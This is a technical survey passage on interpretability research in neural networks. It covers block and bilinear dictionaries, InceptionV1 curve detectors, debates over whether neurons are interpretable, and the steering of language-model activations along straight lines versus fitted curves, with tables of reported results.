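Other methods change how a unit responds to an activation. SMixAE, which Francel proposed in 2026 for language models, gives each group its own small encoder but passes the activation through a softened ReLU first. When Fel and colleagues removed that step and selected groups by length for each activation separately, SMixAE's score on the artificial shapes rose from 0.71 to 0.85. The improvement supports their argument against the ReLU, though the change in how groups were selected may also have contributed.

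Bilinear autoencoders use products. An ordinary feature depends on w·x, the dot product of one direction with the activation. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, multiply two such dot products, and train the decoder to rebuild the products of all pairs of entries in the activation instead of the activation itself. Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, build units from squares:

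z = c₁(w₁·x)² + c₂(w₂·x)² + …

If both coefficients are 1 and the two directions are perpendicular, z is constant around a circle in their plane. One unit can therefore detect that a month is present, whichever month it is. If the second coefficient is −1, the unit detects the first direction when the second is absent. Researchers can work out these shapes from the weights, without running any text through the model. In Qwen 3.5, the method found units for years and for places in the United States.

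Squaring discards the sign, so an activation and its opposite give the same z. If the months lie on a circle centred on the origin, z is therefore the same for January and July. To find the month, a researcher has to project the activation onto the unit's directions, as with a block.

None of these units represents a hierarchy such as pets and cats. Costa and colleagues proposed matching pursuit for that purpose in 2025. It picks the direction that best fits the activation, subtracts its contribution and then searches what is left. It could pick a general feature for pets first and a more specific one for cats second, even if the two directions overlap. This assumes that the method extracts general features before specific ones, and a poor first choice affects every later step. In *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, Li and Ren instead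 divide the dictionary into five groups with progressively weaker sparsity penalties, so that specific features are less likely to absorb general ones.

A dictionary could also build in a symmetry. A unit for a repeating variable might consist of several planes, with the activation rotating in each as the variable advances, twice as fast in the second plane as in the first. That would suit curves made of sines and cosines, such as Haiku's character count, but not bracket depth in the Gemma model where only depth 0 stands apart. The researcher would also have to choose the symmetry before training, which loses part of the advantage of an unsupervised method.

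| Method | Unit | Assumed geometry | Main evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | One direction | Sum of rays | Interpretable features in many models | Splits curves |
| BSF | Block of directions | Sum of points in flat subspaces | Artificial shapes, DINOv3 | One size for all blocks |
| SASA | Group with a penalty on its dimensions | Same as a BSF | Less absorption in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B | Less accurate, lower label scores |
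| SMixAE | Group with its own encoder | Sum of low-dimensional parts | Partial recovery of artificial shapes | Softened ReLU distorts shapes |
| MFA | Centre with local directions | One region per activation | Locating and steering concepts in Llama and Gemma | Can't add concepts together |
| Bilinear autoencoder | Weighted sum of squares | Ellipsoids and similar surfaces | Manifolds in Qwen 3.5 | Ignores sign |

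### Choosing the size of a block

Every method that uses blocks requires a choice of block size. A block that is too small splits a concept, and one that is too large can hold several concepts. Fel and colleagues used description length as a guide for DINOv3 and settled on blocks of three directions for most of their examples, but they used blocks of 16 for Stable Diffusion XL. Shafran and colleagues fixed the size at ten directions as a compromise between detail and the compute needed for training.

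The number of directions per group can decide the result. When Dalili and Mahdavi reduced their groups in GPT-2 from six directions to two, average absorption for concept families rose from 24% to 43%, almost as bad as the best ordinary SAE. Two directions are enough to represent an ideal circle of weekdays, but evidently not weekdays and other families as they occur in real text.

SASA's penalty on unused dimensions is a promising way to avoid giving every group the same size, but it only partly works. On artificial data, it left groups matched to eight-dimensional features at an average effective rank of 7.9. It lowered the average for groups matched to one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, although one dimension would have been enough.

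This affects how to read the results from DINOv3, because BSFs have no penalty of this kind and training will use spare directions for anything that reduces the error. If a group for a one-dimensional feature can have an effective rank of 4 or more, finding several dimensions in a block doesn't show that the concept has several. Fel and colleagues used a different measure and a different model, so the figures aren't directly comparable. A good control would be to train the same BSFs on artificial activations made only of single directions and measure the stable rank of their blocks.

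### Labelling a block

Tests of automatic labels suggest that a block is no easier to label than the features it replaces, even though a researcher reads one description of months instead of twelve. In the test that Dalili and Mahdavi used, a language model writes a description of a unit from examples and then uses it to predict which other passages activate the unit. SASA groups scored 83%, and the SAEs 86% to 88%. The difference is small, but the test used only the length of a group's contribution, so it measured how well a label describes when a group is active and ignored the position inside the group, which is the reason for having a group.

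For example, one group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons, each in its own region of a six-dimensional space. "Time" is a fair label for the group, but it is less informative than the label "months" on a single feature. A full description would need a label for the group, a map of its regions and an account of how activations vary within each one. Dalili and Mahdavi acknowledge that learning a subspace doesn't provide meaningful coordinates and that they often have to inspect groups by hand.

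Shafran and colleagues report a better result for regions, with 96% of the mixture's parts interpretable when weighted by size, compared with 29% of SAE features. But they judged the two differently. They judged an SAE feature by whether its published description fitted the text. For a position inside a region, annotators looked at whether nearby activations shared a theme that distant ones lacked. SAE descriptions are often incomplete even when the feature is meaningful, so some of the gap reflects the quality of the descriptions.

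### Finding what the method assumes

A dictionary can only return the kind of unit it was designed to have. Fel and colleagues take this point from Hindupur and colleagues, who in 2025 described a duality between an SAE's architecture and the geometry it assumes. An SAE feature is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can pick out a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from the rest. A squared unit responds to distance from the origin along a line, in either direction. An MFA region covers the points near its centre.

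A BSF can only return blocks, so finding them is not evidence that a network uses blocks. The same is true of SAEs and features. Fel and colleagues accept this and call any such method a hypothesis about how activations arise. But these hypotheses overlap. If three discrete features often occur together, a block could hold all three, and its codes would form a three-dimensional cloud. Defenders of atomic features would call the block a bundle of separate features, and good reconstruction wouldn't prove them wrong.

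Dooms and colleagues report that bilinear autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recover the same subspace of the activations, although their dictionary entries differ. Gerasimov and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed only the random seed of an SAE. Both results suggest that the subspace is more likely than any particular set of units inside it to reflect something in the network. But the bilinear variants are all quadratic, so agreement between an SAE, a BSF and a mixture would be stronger evidence.

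Another approach, supervised multi-dimensional scaling (Tiblias et al., 2025), compares how well several candidate shapes, such as a line or a circle, fit the representation of a variable. This treats the shape as a hypothesis, though only for variables that someone has already chosen and labelled.

Dalili and Mahdavi averaged the codes for each month within one SASA group, and the twelve averages formed a ring in calendar order. The averages show the order of the months but not whether the model uses the space between them. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026), which questions the circular account of weekdays, collects natural text that ends in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the other six. If the seven points shift together when the preceding text changes, an activation can land between two days without moving around a ring. A block contains both that shift and any real movement around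 the ring in the same subspace, so a plot of the block can't separate them.

### Whether blocks suit language

The most complete evidence for BSFs comes from vision, where neighbouring patches of an image often show the same object from slightly different positions. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity, applied directly, would suit language and video poorly, because activations in those domains also have structure over time. A block dictionary still treats every token separately, a fault Lubana and colleagues found in ordinary SAEs.

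The results for SASA are more encouraging than that warning suggests. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, groups of directions reduced absorption and kept the members of a family together. But both models are old and small by current standards, and most of the ten families are lists of words. Months and weekdays have a cyclic order, but a dictionary can identify one of twelve months without representing anything between them.

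Haiku's character count would be a harder test. It takes up about six dimensions, so blocks of three, which did best in DINOv3, would have to split it. Blocks of six might contain it but would leave five dimensions unused for every one-dimensional concept. A useful dictionary for language models may therefore need blocks of different sizes, with single features as the smallest.

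## Curve detectors in InceptionV1: neurons, features and rotations

The curve detectors that Fel and colleagues grouped into one block are a classic case study in interpretability. They belong to InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that many early interpretability researchers studied. Between 2020 and 2026, researchers described the detectors first as neurons, then as SAE features and then as a block, so we can see what each new description added.

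### From ten neurons to one block

*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata et al., 2020) examines ten neurons in 3b, an early layer. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves at one orientation, and its response weakens gradually as the curve rotates away from that orientation. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on the response. Together the ten neurons cover every orientation, and they are active at only about 10% of positions in an image.

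This description lets us predict how a neuron will respond to a new curve, but it has no unit for an orientation between two neurons' preferred orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024), Gorton used SAE features to recover curve detectors that had no neuron of their own. If curve detectors form a family ordered by angle, we can predict a detector wherever the family has a gap. The SAE could fill the gap because a feature can combine several neurons.

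Fel and colleagues generated images of curves at many angles and compared the responses of the neurons, the SAE features and their block. Each neuron or feature responded to part of the full rotation, while the block's activations changed smoothly throughout it. On this account no detector is missing, because every angle has a matching position in the block. Some of the block's components also went through more than one cycle as the curve rotated once, which earlier studies had not documented.

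### What the harmonics add

These components are harmonics, waves that repeat a whole number of times in one full turn. Suppose a curve starts in the orientation of the letter C and rotates by an angle θ. The first harmonic consists of cos θ and sin θ, and the second of cos 2θ and sin 2θ. The table gives the cosine part of each.

| Angle of the C | 0° | 90° | 180° | 270° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First harmonic, cos θ | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
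| Second harmonic, cos 2θ | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

After half a turn, the C faces backwards. The first harmonic changes from 1 to −1, but the second has the same value as before. A neuron that depends only on the second harmonic therefore responds equally to a C and a backwards C, but differently to a C on its side.

Olah and colleagues noticed in 2020 that the responses of some families of curve-detecting neurons in InceptionV1 repeat every 180 degrees instead of every 360. Fel and colleagues conclude that these neurons read the second harmonic. Neither a list of neurons nor a list of SAE features gave any reason to expect them. The block explained this observation but did not predict it, since the observation was already six years old.

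The second harmonic can also help build an ordinary curve detector by narrowing its response. A neuron that computed ReLU(cos θ) would be active for any curve within 90 degrees of its preferred orientation, while one that computed ReLU(cos θ + cos 2θ) would be active only within 60 degrees. Conversely, if ten neurons have evenly spaced preferred orientations and responses of the same shape, PCA on their joint activity will return such harmonics. Fel and colleagues call the harmonics symmetries that the model has learned, but they may be just another way to describe ten overlapping detectors. Researchers could test whether they are more than that by deleting one harmonic and checking whether later layers lose the corresponding distinction.

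### The case for the neuron

A block has no preferred axes, so it doesn't explain why InceptionV1 has ten curve neurons at particular orientations. The network does have preferred axes here, called a privileged basis, because it applies a nonlinearity to each neuron separately. The neurons are parts of the original computation, whereas an SAE's directions and a block's axes come from training a second model.

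In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers should go back to studying neurons. He had worked on the 2020 curve study, and Goodfire also credits him on the block research. Researchers had moved away from neurons because so many seemed polysemantic. If superposition was the cause, they would have to unfold a network with a dictionary before they could study it. Cammarata now thinks researchers had misread the best-known evidence for this view, including evidence he had published himself.

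The most famous example is a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. 高 (2026) reports in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* that Cammarata's team examined what suppresses the neuron as well as what activates it, using synthetic images closer to real ones than those earlier methods produced. V shapes, including a fox's face, a jet of flame and the spray from a fireboat, activate the neuron, while round shapes suppress it.

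The other example is a circuit in which a car feature's signal spreads into a group of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had thought that the network was storing the car in an arbitrary combination of neurons, from which later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera and feed both the car circuit and the dog circuit. Dogs dominated the earlier visualisations because the training set contains so many of them.

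Both reinterpretations are plausible, but "V shape" is broad enough to fit many things after the fact. It is a good description only if it predicts how the neuron responds to images that nobody used to choose that description.

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent jumble in what neurons respond to to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its range in small, sensible steps during training. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron respond only to "iy" and "do it yourself" would think the two were unrelated.

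Cammarata's strongest evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. With an improved architecture but the same size and training data, the share of easily interpretable neurons in the last layer rose from almost none to between 99% and 100%. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars, which split into particular kinds of car in the larger versions. The original network's size therefore did not make hard-to-interpret neurons unavoidable. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* had already distinguished superposition from polysemanticity by describing three ways in which neurons could respond to several things without superposition.

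According to 高, in one retraining experiment Cammarata cut layer 3b from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one, which responded to curves and loops, replaced ten detectors for separate orientations. This is good evidence against arbitrary packing. But a single neuron that responds to curves at any angle can't also encode the angle for later layers, because locating a point on a circle takes at least two numbers. The smaller network seems to have kept an interpretable category for curves by discarding most of the continuous information about their angle.

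### Neurons in language models

Early results for language models were much worse than for vision. When Bricken and colleagues rated neurons in a one-layer model for interpretability, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Neurons in modern language models can have strongly positive or strongly negative activations, and each sign is called a pole. Cammarata now estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main function, often with small related ones, while about 7% have two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

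Part of the improvement comes from looking in the right place. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, point out that earlier comparisons with SAEs had used the output of an MLP, after it has already mixed its neurons together. They measured the neurons before the mixing. Their main test was subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, where the model has to prefer "have" to "has" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked the neurons by estimated effect, kept the top ones, and set the rest to their average values. Their measure of success was

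faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit of the right verb minus the logit of the wrong one, C is the model with only the chosen neurons intact, M is the whole model, and ∅ is the model with every neuron set to its average. A perfect circuit scores 1.

Measuring before the mixing made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. With a better method for estimating effects as well, circuits of about 200 neurons were almost perfectly faithful, which matches circuits made of SAE features. Arora and colleagues also repeated Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas example in Llama. They found small sets of neurons that handle particular steps, such as getting from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by steering them. A neuron circuit needs no error nodes because the neurons include all of the MLP's computation.

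A sparse circuit could still consist of neurons that nobody can describe. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the November companion to Cammarata's essay, tested descriptions directly. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. They traced what drives each neuron and what its output affects, then grouped these connections into "modes", each a distinct role. Most neurons had one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. AI agents then ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a short description of it, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

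- Given only the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy.
- The researchers disabled the neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from the description. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.
- A model used the description to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

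The first test is fairly easy to pass, since a passage about Colorado rarely resembles random text. The other two are harder to pass with a vague label, and they address the concern about descriptions that fit only after the fact.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what a neuron adds to the residual stream instead of what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and to one about the fourth Gospel, the Gospel of John. The questions have little in common, but the neuron promotes "John" in both cases. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Part 2*, however, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

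### What counts as one job

The 90% figure depends on how different the researcher thinks two uses must be to count as separate jobs. The same idiom in two languages could be one job or two. The figure also depends on how weak an activation the researcher is willing to count. Cammarata's example is a neuron for the *Titanic*, whose weak activations extend to other voyages and to steam engines. Including them makes the neuron look less specific, though not arbitrary. He calls the audits preliminary and advises readers to treat the number as a rough indication. In the smaller sets he examined more closely, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when counting only strong activations.

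Tigges and colleagues justify concentrating on strong activations by showing that weak ones matter little. When they switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts at each token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss to 23 open models and found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a greater number. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to 286,000.

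These numbers are compatible with Arora and colleagues' 200 neurons, which only had to preserve one choice between two verbs. But they show how much work remains after every neuron has a label. inneratom-ai also found that the companion study's 7.8% figure leaves out an expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under the same rule. The group has announced its own labelling study to test the 90% claim but has not yet published it.

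Other replies concern how much legible neurons would explain. Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, gives three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated current understanding of the best models' internals at under 0.01%. Hilton's estimate and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, because researchers could know what each neuron does and still understand very little about how hundreds of thousands of them produce an answer.

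testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, objects that the results depend on which texts the researchers used. The post proposes trying jailbreaks, gibberish and sequences whose rule a model can learn only from the prompt. The last of these would be especially informative here, since the belief-state experiments found some of the clearest continuous geometry in sequences of that kind.

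### One neuron as a sample of a circle

A neuron can pass all these tests and still be part of a continuous code. "Curves that open to the right" concisely describes one curve detector in layer 3b. This would predict the neuron's responses and help someone draw an image that activates it. But the description leaves out the other nine neurons that sample the same circle of orientations.

Weak activations matter more under this interpretation. Suppose the ten neurons prefer orientations 36 degrees apart and the curve is at 12 degrees. The neuron at 0 degrees responds most strongly and the one at 36 degrees more weakly, and their relative strengths show where the curve lies. If we used only the strongest neuron, we would estimate the orientation as 0 degrees. Across all orientations, estimates made this way would be off by an average of 9 degrees.

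A small rise in average loss can't rule out a code of this kind. When Gurnee and colleagues deleted Haiku's representation of character count, predictions became much worse only where a line was about to end. Most tokens don't depend on that variable, so average loss over ordinary text would barely rise. A better test would leave the strongest curve neuron alone and swap the activations of the neurons on either side of it, which turns the pattern for 12 degrees into the pattern for −12. If later layers then respond as they do to a curve at −12 degrees, the weaker activations carry part of the orientation and a list of separate detectors is incomplete. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

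Neurons and geometry may each suit a different part of a transformer. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, which needs compression much more, but not in MLP neurons, because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, similarly expects something like a block dictionary to work for the residual stream in The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*. He considers MLPs fairly sparse and already tractable, and would use a third method for attention. This division doesn't help with the curve detectors, because InceptionV1 has no residual stream and the ten neurons and the circle both describe the same layer.

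## Steering between weekdays: straight lines and fitted curves

An accurate description of a representation should help researchers change what the network does. They can test this by steering, which means editing activations while the network runs. If a network represents a variable along a curve, an edit that follows the curve should give better control than one that follows a straight line.

### The straight path

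Most steering methods add a fixed vector to an activation:

h′ = h + αv, where v = μ₁ − μ₀

Here μ₁ is the average activation on examples of the desired behaviour, μ₀ is the average on examples of the opposite, and α sets the steering strength. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) calls this the dominant method and finds the linear representation hypothesis behind it "surprisingly robust" for many tasks. A geometric method therefore has to improve on something that often works. Researchers have used single directions to control honesty, harmlessness and refusal, although *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) notes that success varies with the dataset.

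The same vector can move a model from one value of a variable to another. If μ₀ is the average activation for Monday and μ₁ the average for Thursday, the path is

line(t) = (1 − t)μ₀ + tμ₁, with t going from 0 to 1

Suppose the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, with Monday at 0 degrees, Tuesday at 51, Wednesday at 103 and Thursday at 154. Halfway along the straight line from Monday to Thursday, the vector points at 77 degrees, midway between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its length is only cos 77° = 0.22. Along the arc from Monday to Thursday, the vector keeps a length of 1 and passes through Tuesday and Wednesday.

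On a perfect circle, then, the straight path would point the right way, and Tuesday and Wednesday would still score highest, but the differences between the days would shrink to 22% of their normal size. Stretching the vector back to its full length would fix this without a fitted curve. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found that direction carries most of the information about a concept in seven language models, but that length affects stability. When steering was strong, modestly longer activations reduced perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by a factor of up to 1.8.

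Real loops also contain faster waves, as Karkada and colleagues showed for the months. At the halfway point, the line multiplies a wave that completes k cycles around the loop by cos(k × 77°). This factor is 0.22 for the first wave, −0.90 for the second and −0.62 for the third. A negative factor means the wave points opposite to its direction halfway along the arc. If the faster waves are strong enough, the midpoint will resemble Monday and Thursday more than the days between them, and a model steered along the line should jump from one to the other.

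### A curve through the averages

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B using simple additions with weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded the residual stream at the last token in layer 28, reduced it to 64 dimensions with PCA, and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of joined polynomials, through the averages. The curves for weekdays and months close into loops, while those for letters and ages have two ends.

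A function s converts a position u on the curve into an activation. Manifold steering moves the position steadily from its starting value to its final one:

curve(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

The researchers took 50 points along each path, inserted each into 16 prompts, and recorded the probabilities Llama gave to the possible answers. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Near the middle of some paths, the combined probability of unrelated tokens was higher than that of any single answer.

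To measure how natural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve, this time through Llama's average output distributions for each answer. They compared every steered output p with the nearest point q on this curve, using the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the distributions are identical. They added up the distances at all 50 points and called the total energy, so lower is better.

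| Task | Energy, straight line | Energy, fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

The fitted curve reduced energy by a factor of 2.8 on average, but the absolute benefit depends heavily on the task. The straight weekday path had an energy of 0.93 over 50 points, which means its outputs overlapped with natural ones by about 98% on average, compared with 99% for the curve. For ages, the overlap was 76% on the line and 90% on the curve. The straight weekday path probably does so well because Llama gives "Monday" a high probability along the first part and "Thursday" a high probability along the last, with only a short unnatural stretch between them. Energy also doesn't measure progress along the path, so a path that stayed at Monday would score almost perfectly.

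Wurgaft and colleagues then chose a sequence of outputs along the second curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce it. The resulting paths bent towards the curve in activation space. For weekdays, their fit to that curve had an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. For ages, the figures were 0.47 and 0.24. This is better evidence for the curve than the energy scores are, because many different activations could have produced the same outputs.

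The method also works with two coordinates. The researchers gave Llama long random walks over a five-by-five grid of unrelated nouns, and the model had to infer from them which words were neighbours. They fitted a curved surface to the activations and could then move Llama's predictions horizontally across the grid without changing the vertical position, or vertically without changing the horizontal position.

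### How much the curve contributes

Part of the success follows from how the spline is fitted. It passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, so an edit that follows it would insert typical Tuesday and Wednesday activations on the way to Thursday even if Llama stored the days as seven separate features.

The jump would also occur if each day were a separate feature with its own perpendicular direction. The point halfway between Monday and Thursday would then contain half of each and nothing of Tuesday or Wednesday. In this case, all three waves are equally strong and every pair of days is equally far apart. The jump is therefore evidence against a flat circle, but it doesn't distinguish a strongly bent curve from separate features.

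A more informative baseline would be a chain of short straight lines from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Someone with seven weekday features could follow that route by fading one feature out as the next fades in. If the weekday averages lay on an ideal circle, the vector would never fall below 90% of its normal length. If the spline gave more natural outputs than the chain, the improvement would have to come from how the spline curves between the averages.

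The two methods in the published comparison also differ in how much of the activation they change. According to the paper's appendix, manifold steering edits only the 64 PCA dimensions, whereas the straight-line method replaces the whole activation. Some of the difference in energy could come from information about the prompt that the straight-line method erases. Steering along a straight line within the same 64 dimensions would be a fairer test.

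Steering at layer 28 also reveals little about how Llama adds, since Feucht and colleagues found that the addition happens well before that layer. Wurgaft and colleagues edit the answer after Llama has computed it and list controlling intermediate variables as future work.

Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, show that the spline isn't the only useful path. They trained an encoder to map activations into a space where distances match the differences between Llama's outputs, then steered along the shortest paths in that space. The encoder needs a list of possible answers, such as the seven day names, but it doesn't need a label for each prompt or a decision about whether the curve closes. On the same four tasks, its outputs were more natural than the baselines' by a factor of 12 for weekdays and 2.4 for months, but less natural for letters and ages. The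 paper claims only that a low-dimensional approximation is useful, not that a true smooth manifold exists, and a steering result couldn't support the stronger claim.

### Curves that aren't there

A spline will pass through almost any set of ordered averages, and PCA can itself introduce waves, as it did with character counts. A plot is therefore convincing only if it is compared with a null model, which shows what the same analysis would produce if the structure were absent.

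This check is particularly important for Wurgaft and colleagues' result on ages. They measured the distance between each pair of ages along the activation curve and along the output curve, and the two sets of distances correlated at 0.999. But the correlation would be high even if the average activations for the 91 ages were scattered at random, because a curve forced through them in numerical order would still put 20 and 60 about forty steps apart, and so would the curve through the outputs. A good control would shuffle the ages, fit both curves in the shuffled order and repeat the comparison. The weekday and month results are less open to this objection because the researchers took the order from the angles of the average activations in the first two PCA directions, not from the calendar.

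The mountain-car experiment has a similar weakness. Its "output" is a distribution over positions that the researchers calculate from an activation's distance to points on the fitted activation curve, so the two curves are bound to agree closely. The images of the car are independent evidence, and they became blurred along the straight path.

Ma and Wolfinger (2026), in *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, object that researchers have never compared some reported structures with a random baseline. They cite Golechha and colleagues, who found that perpendicular directions and polytopes, previously reported as the geometry of categories and hierarchies, also appear for random sets of unrelated concepts. Such arrangements are hard to avoid in a space with thousands of dimensions. The criticism concerns categories and doesn't show that the weekday loop is spurious, since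 random points would rarely fall into calendar order. It does show that researchers need to know how often chance would produce a shape before they treat it as evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general procedure. Researchers run the same analysis on B altered versions of the model, for example with random weights or shuffled labels, and calculate

p = (1 + number of altered versions that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

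If none of 99 altered versions matches the real model, p is 0.01. The result depends on what the alteration destroys. *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?* (2026) uses a series of increasingly strict null models and describes the choice among them as one of the study's most consequential decisions.

Fel and colleagues ran a control of this kind on the curve detectors in InceptionV1. They simulated a response that followed only the first wave, plus a matched amount of noise. The second and third waves each carried about 0.04% of the variance in the simulation, but 18.3% and 12.0% in the network. This rules out noise as the source of these faster waves, but overlap between detectors could still explain them.

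#### Shuffled labels

Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, express each candidate shape as a set of distances between values. For dates on a circle, this is the straight-line distance between their positions, so 31 December is close to 1 January. The method then finds the linear projection W that comes closest to producing those distances:

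minimise Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)²

Here xᵢ and xⱼ are two activations and dᵢⱼ is the distance the hypothesis requires. The researcher scores the projection on activations that weren't used to find it, and repeats the process for lines, semicircles, clusters and other shapes.

As a control, Tiblias and colleagues assigned the labels at random. For durations, the correct labels scored between 2.2 and 2.6 in three models and the random labels about 0.5, on a scale where higher is better, so the method doesn't find a line in arbitrary data. The control is less useful for choosing between shapes, because several often fitted the real data almost equally well. The researchers needed many repeated samples to identify the best one, and they suggest that a model may represent the same variable in more than one valid shape. The best shape also depended on the question. Dates formed a circle when Llama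 was asked who did something first, but clusters when it was asked who was born in a given season.

Adding noise to the projected subspace in Llama 3.2 3B reduced accuracy even when the subspace had only two dimensions, while equal noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. This shows that the model uses information in the subspace, but the result would be the same if the subspace held a few discrete features.

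#### Held-out features

A linear probe for dates would normally target the year itself. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, asks which smooth functions of the year a linear map can read. His Manifold Probe finds the most predictable function, then the next, and so on. It then finds the direction u that goes with each function f and combines them into a curve:

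φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + …

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B's activations for 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. He fitted it on half of them and tested each function on the other half, where a function fitted only to noise should have an R² of about zero or below. When he rotated the first five functions to make each as localised as possible, they separated the decades and had R² values of 0.34 to 0.44 on the test half. The functions therefore capture more than noise, but a decade is also something a discrete feature might represent, so the same curve supports both a geometric description and one based on discrete features.

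Modell then steered the model by adding 100φ(z) to the activation at the end of a title, where z was the target year for the model's answer. The edits made answers within two years of the target more likely, with the largest effects around layers 8 and 14. They hardly affected whether the model answered with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s. Modell compared the results only with the unsteered model, so they don't show that steering with the curve works better than steering with a single direction.

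### Curveball steering

Weekdays have a known order, but most steering targets don't. With only two averages, one for honest answers and one for dishonest ones, the smoothest curve between them is a straight line, so manifold steering reduces to the linear method.

*Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song et al., 2026) avoids this problem by learning the curvature from individual activations. Like linear steering, it needs only examples with and without the behaviour. It uses kernel PCA, which applies PCA to products of an activation's coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. A straight step in this new space usually corresponds to a curved one in the original. The method maps the current activation into the new space, moves it along the difference between the averages of the two sets of examples there, and maps it back approximately. It then adds back the part of the activation that the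 mapping could not represent.

The researchers first compared Curveball with linear steering on artificial activations from patches of a sphere. When the sphere was large, the patches were nearly flat and the two methods performed about equally well. As the curvature increased, linear steering pushed activations further from the data, especially at high steering strengths. Curveball ended about as close to the target as linear steering, or closer, in 72.9% of the conditions they tried.

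They then steered two small language models. For four behaviours, the table shows the percentage-point increase in the probability of choosing the matching answer to a two-option question. "Corrigible" means willing to accept correction. For four tones, the table shows the increase in a judge model's score out of 100.

| Target | Llama 3.2 1B, Curveball | Llama 3.2 1B, linear | Phi-3.5-mini, Curveball | Phi-3.5-mini, linear |
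|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | 24 | 14 | 25.4 | 0.6 |
| Wealth-seeking | 28 | 15 | 6.7 | 2.3 |
| Power-seeking | 47 | 16 | 14.9 | 2.9 |
| Corrigible | 17 | 21 | 93.4 | 2.1 |
| Humorous | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rude | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Excited | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Sad | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

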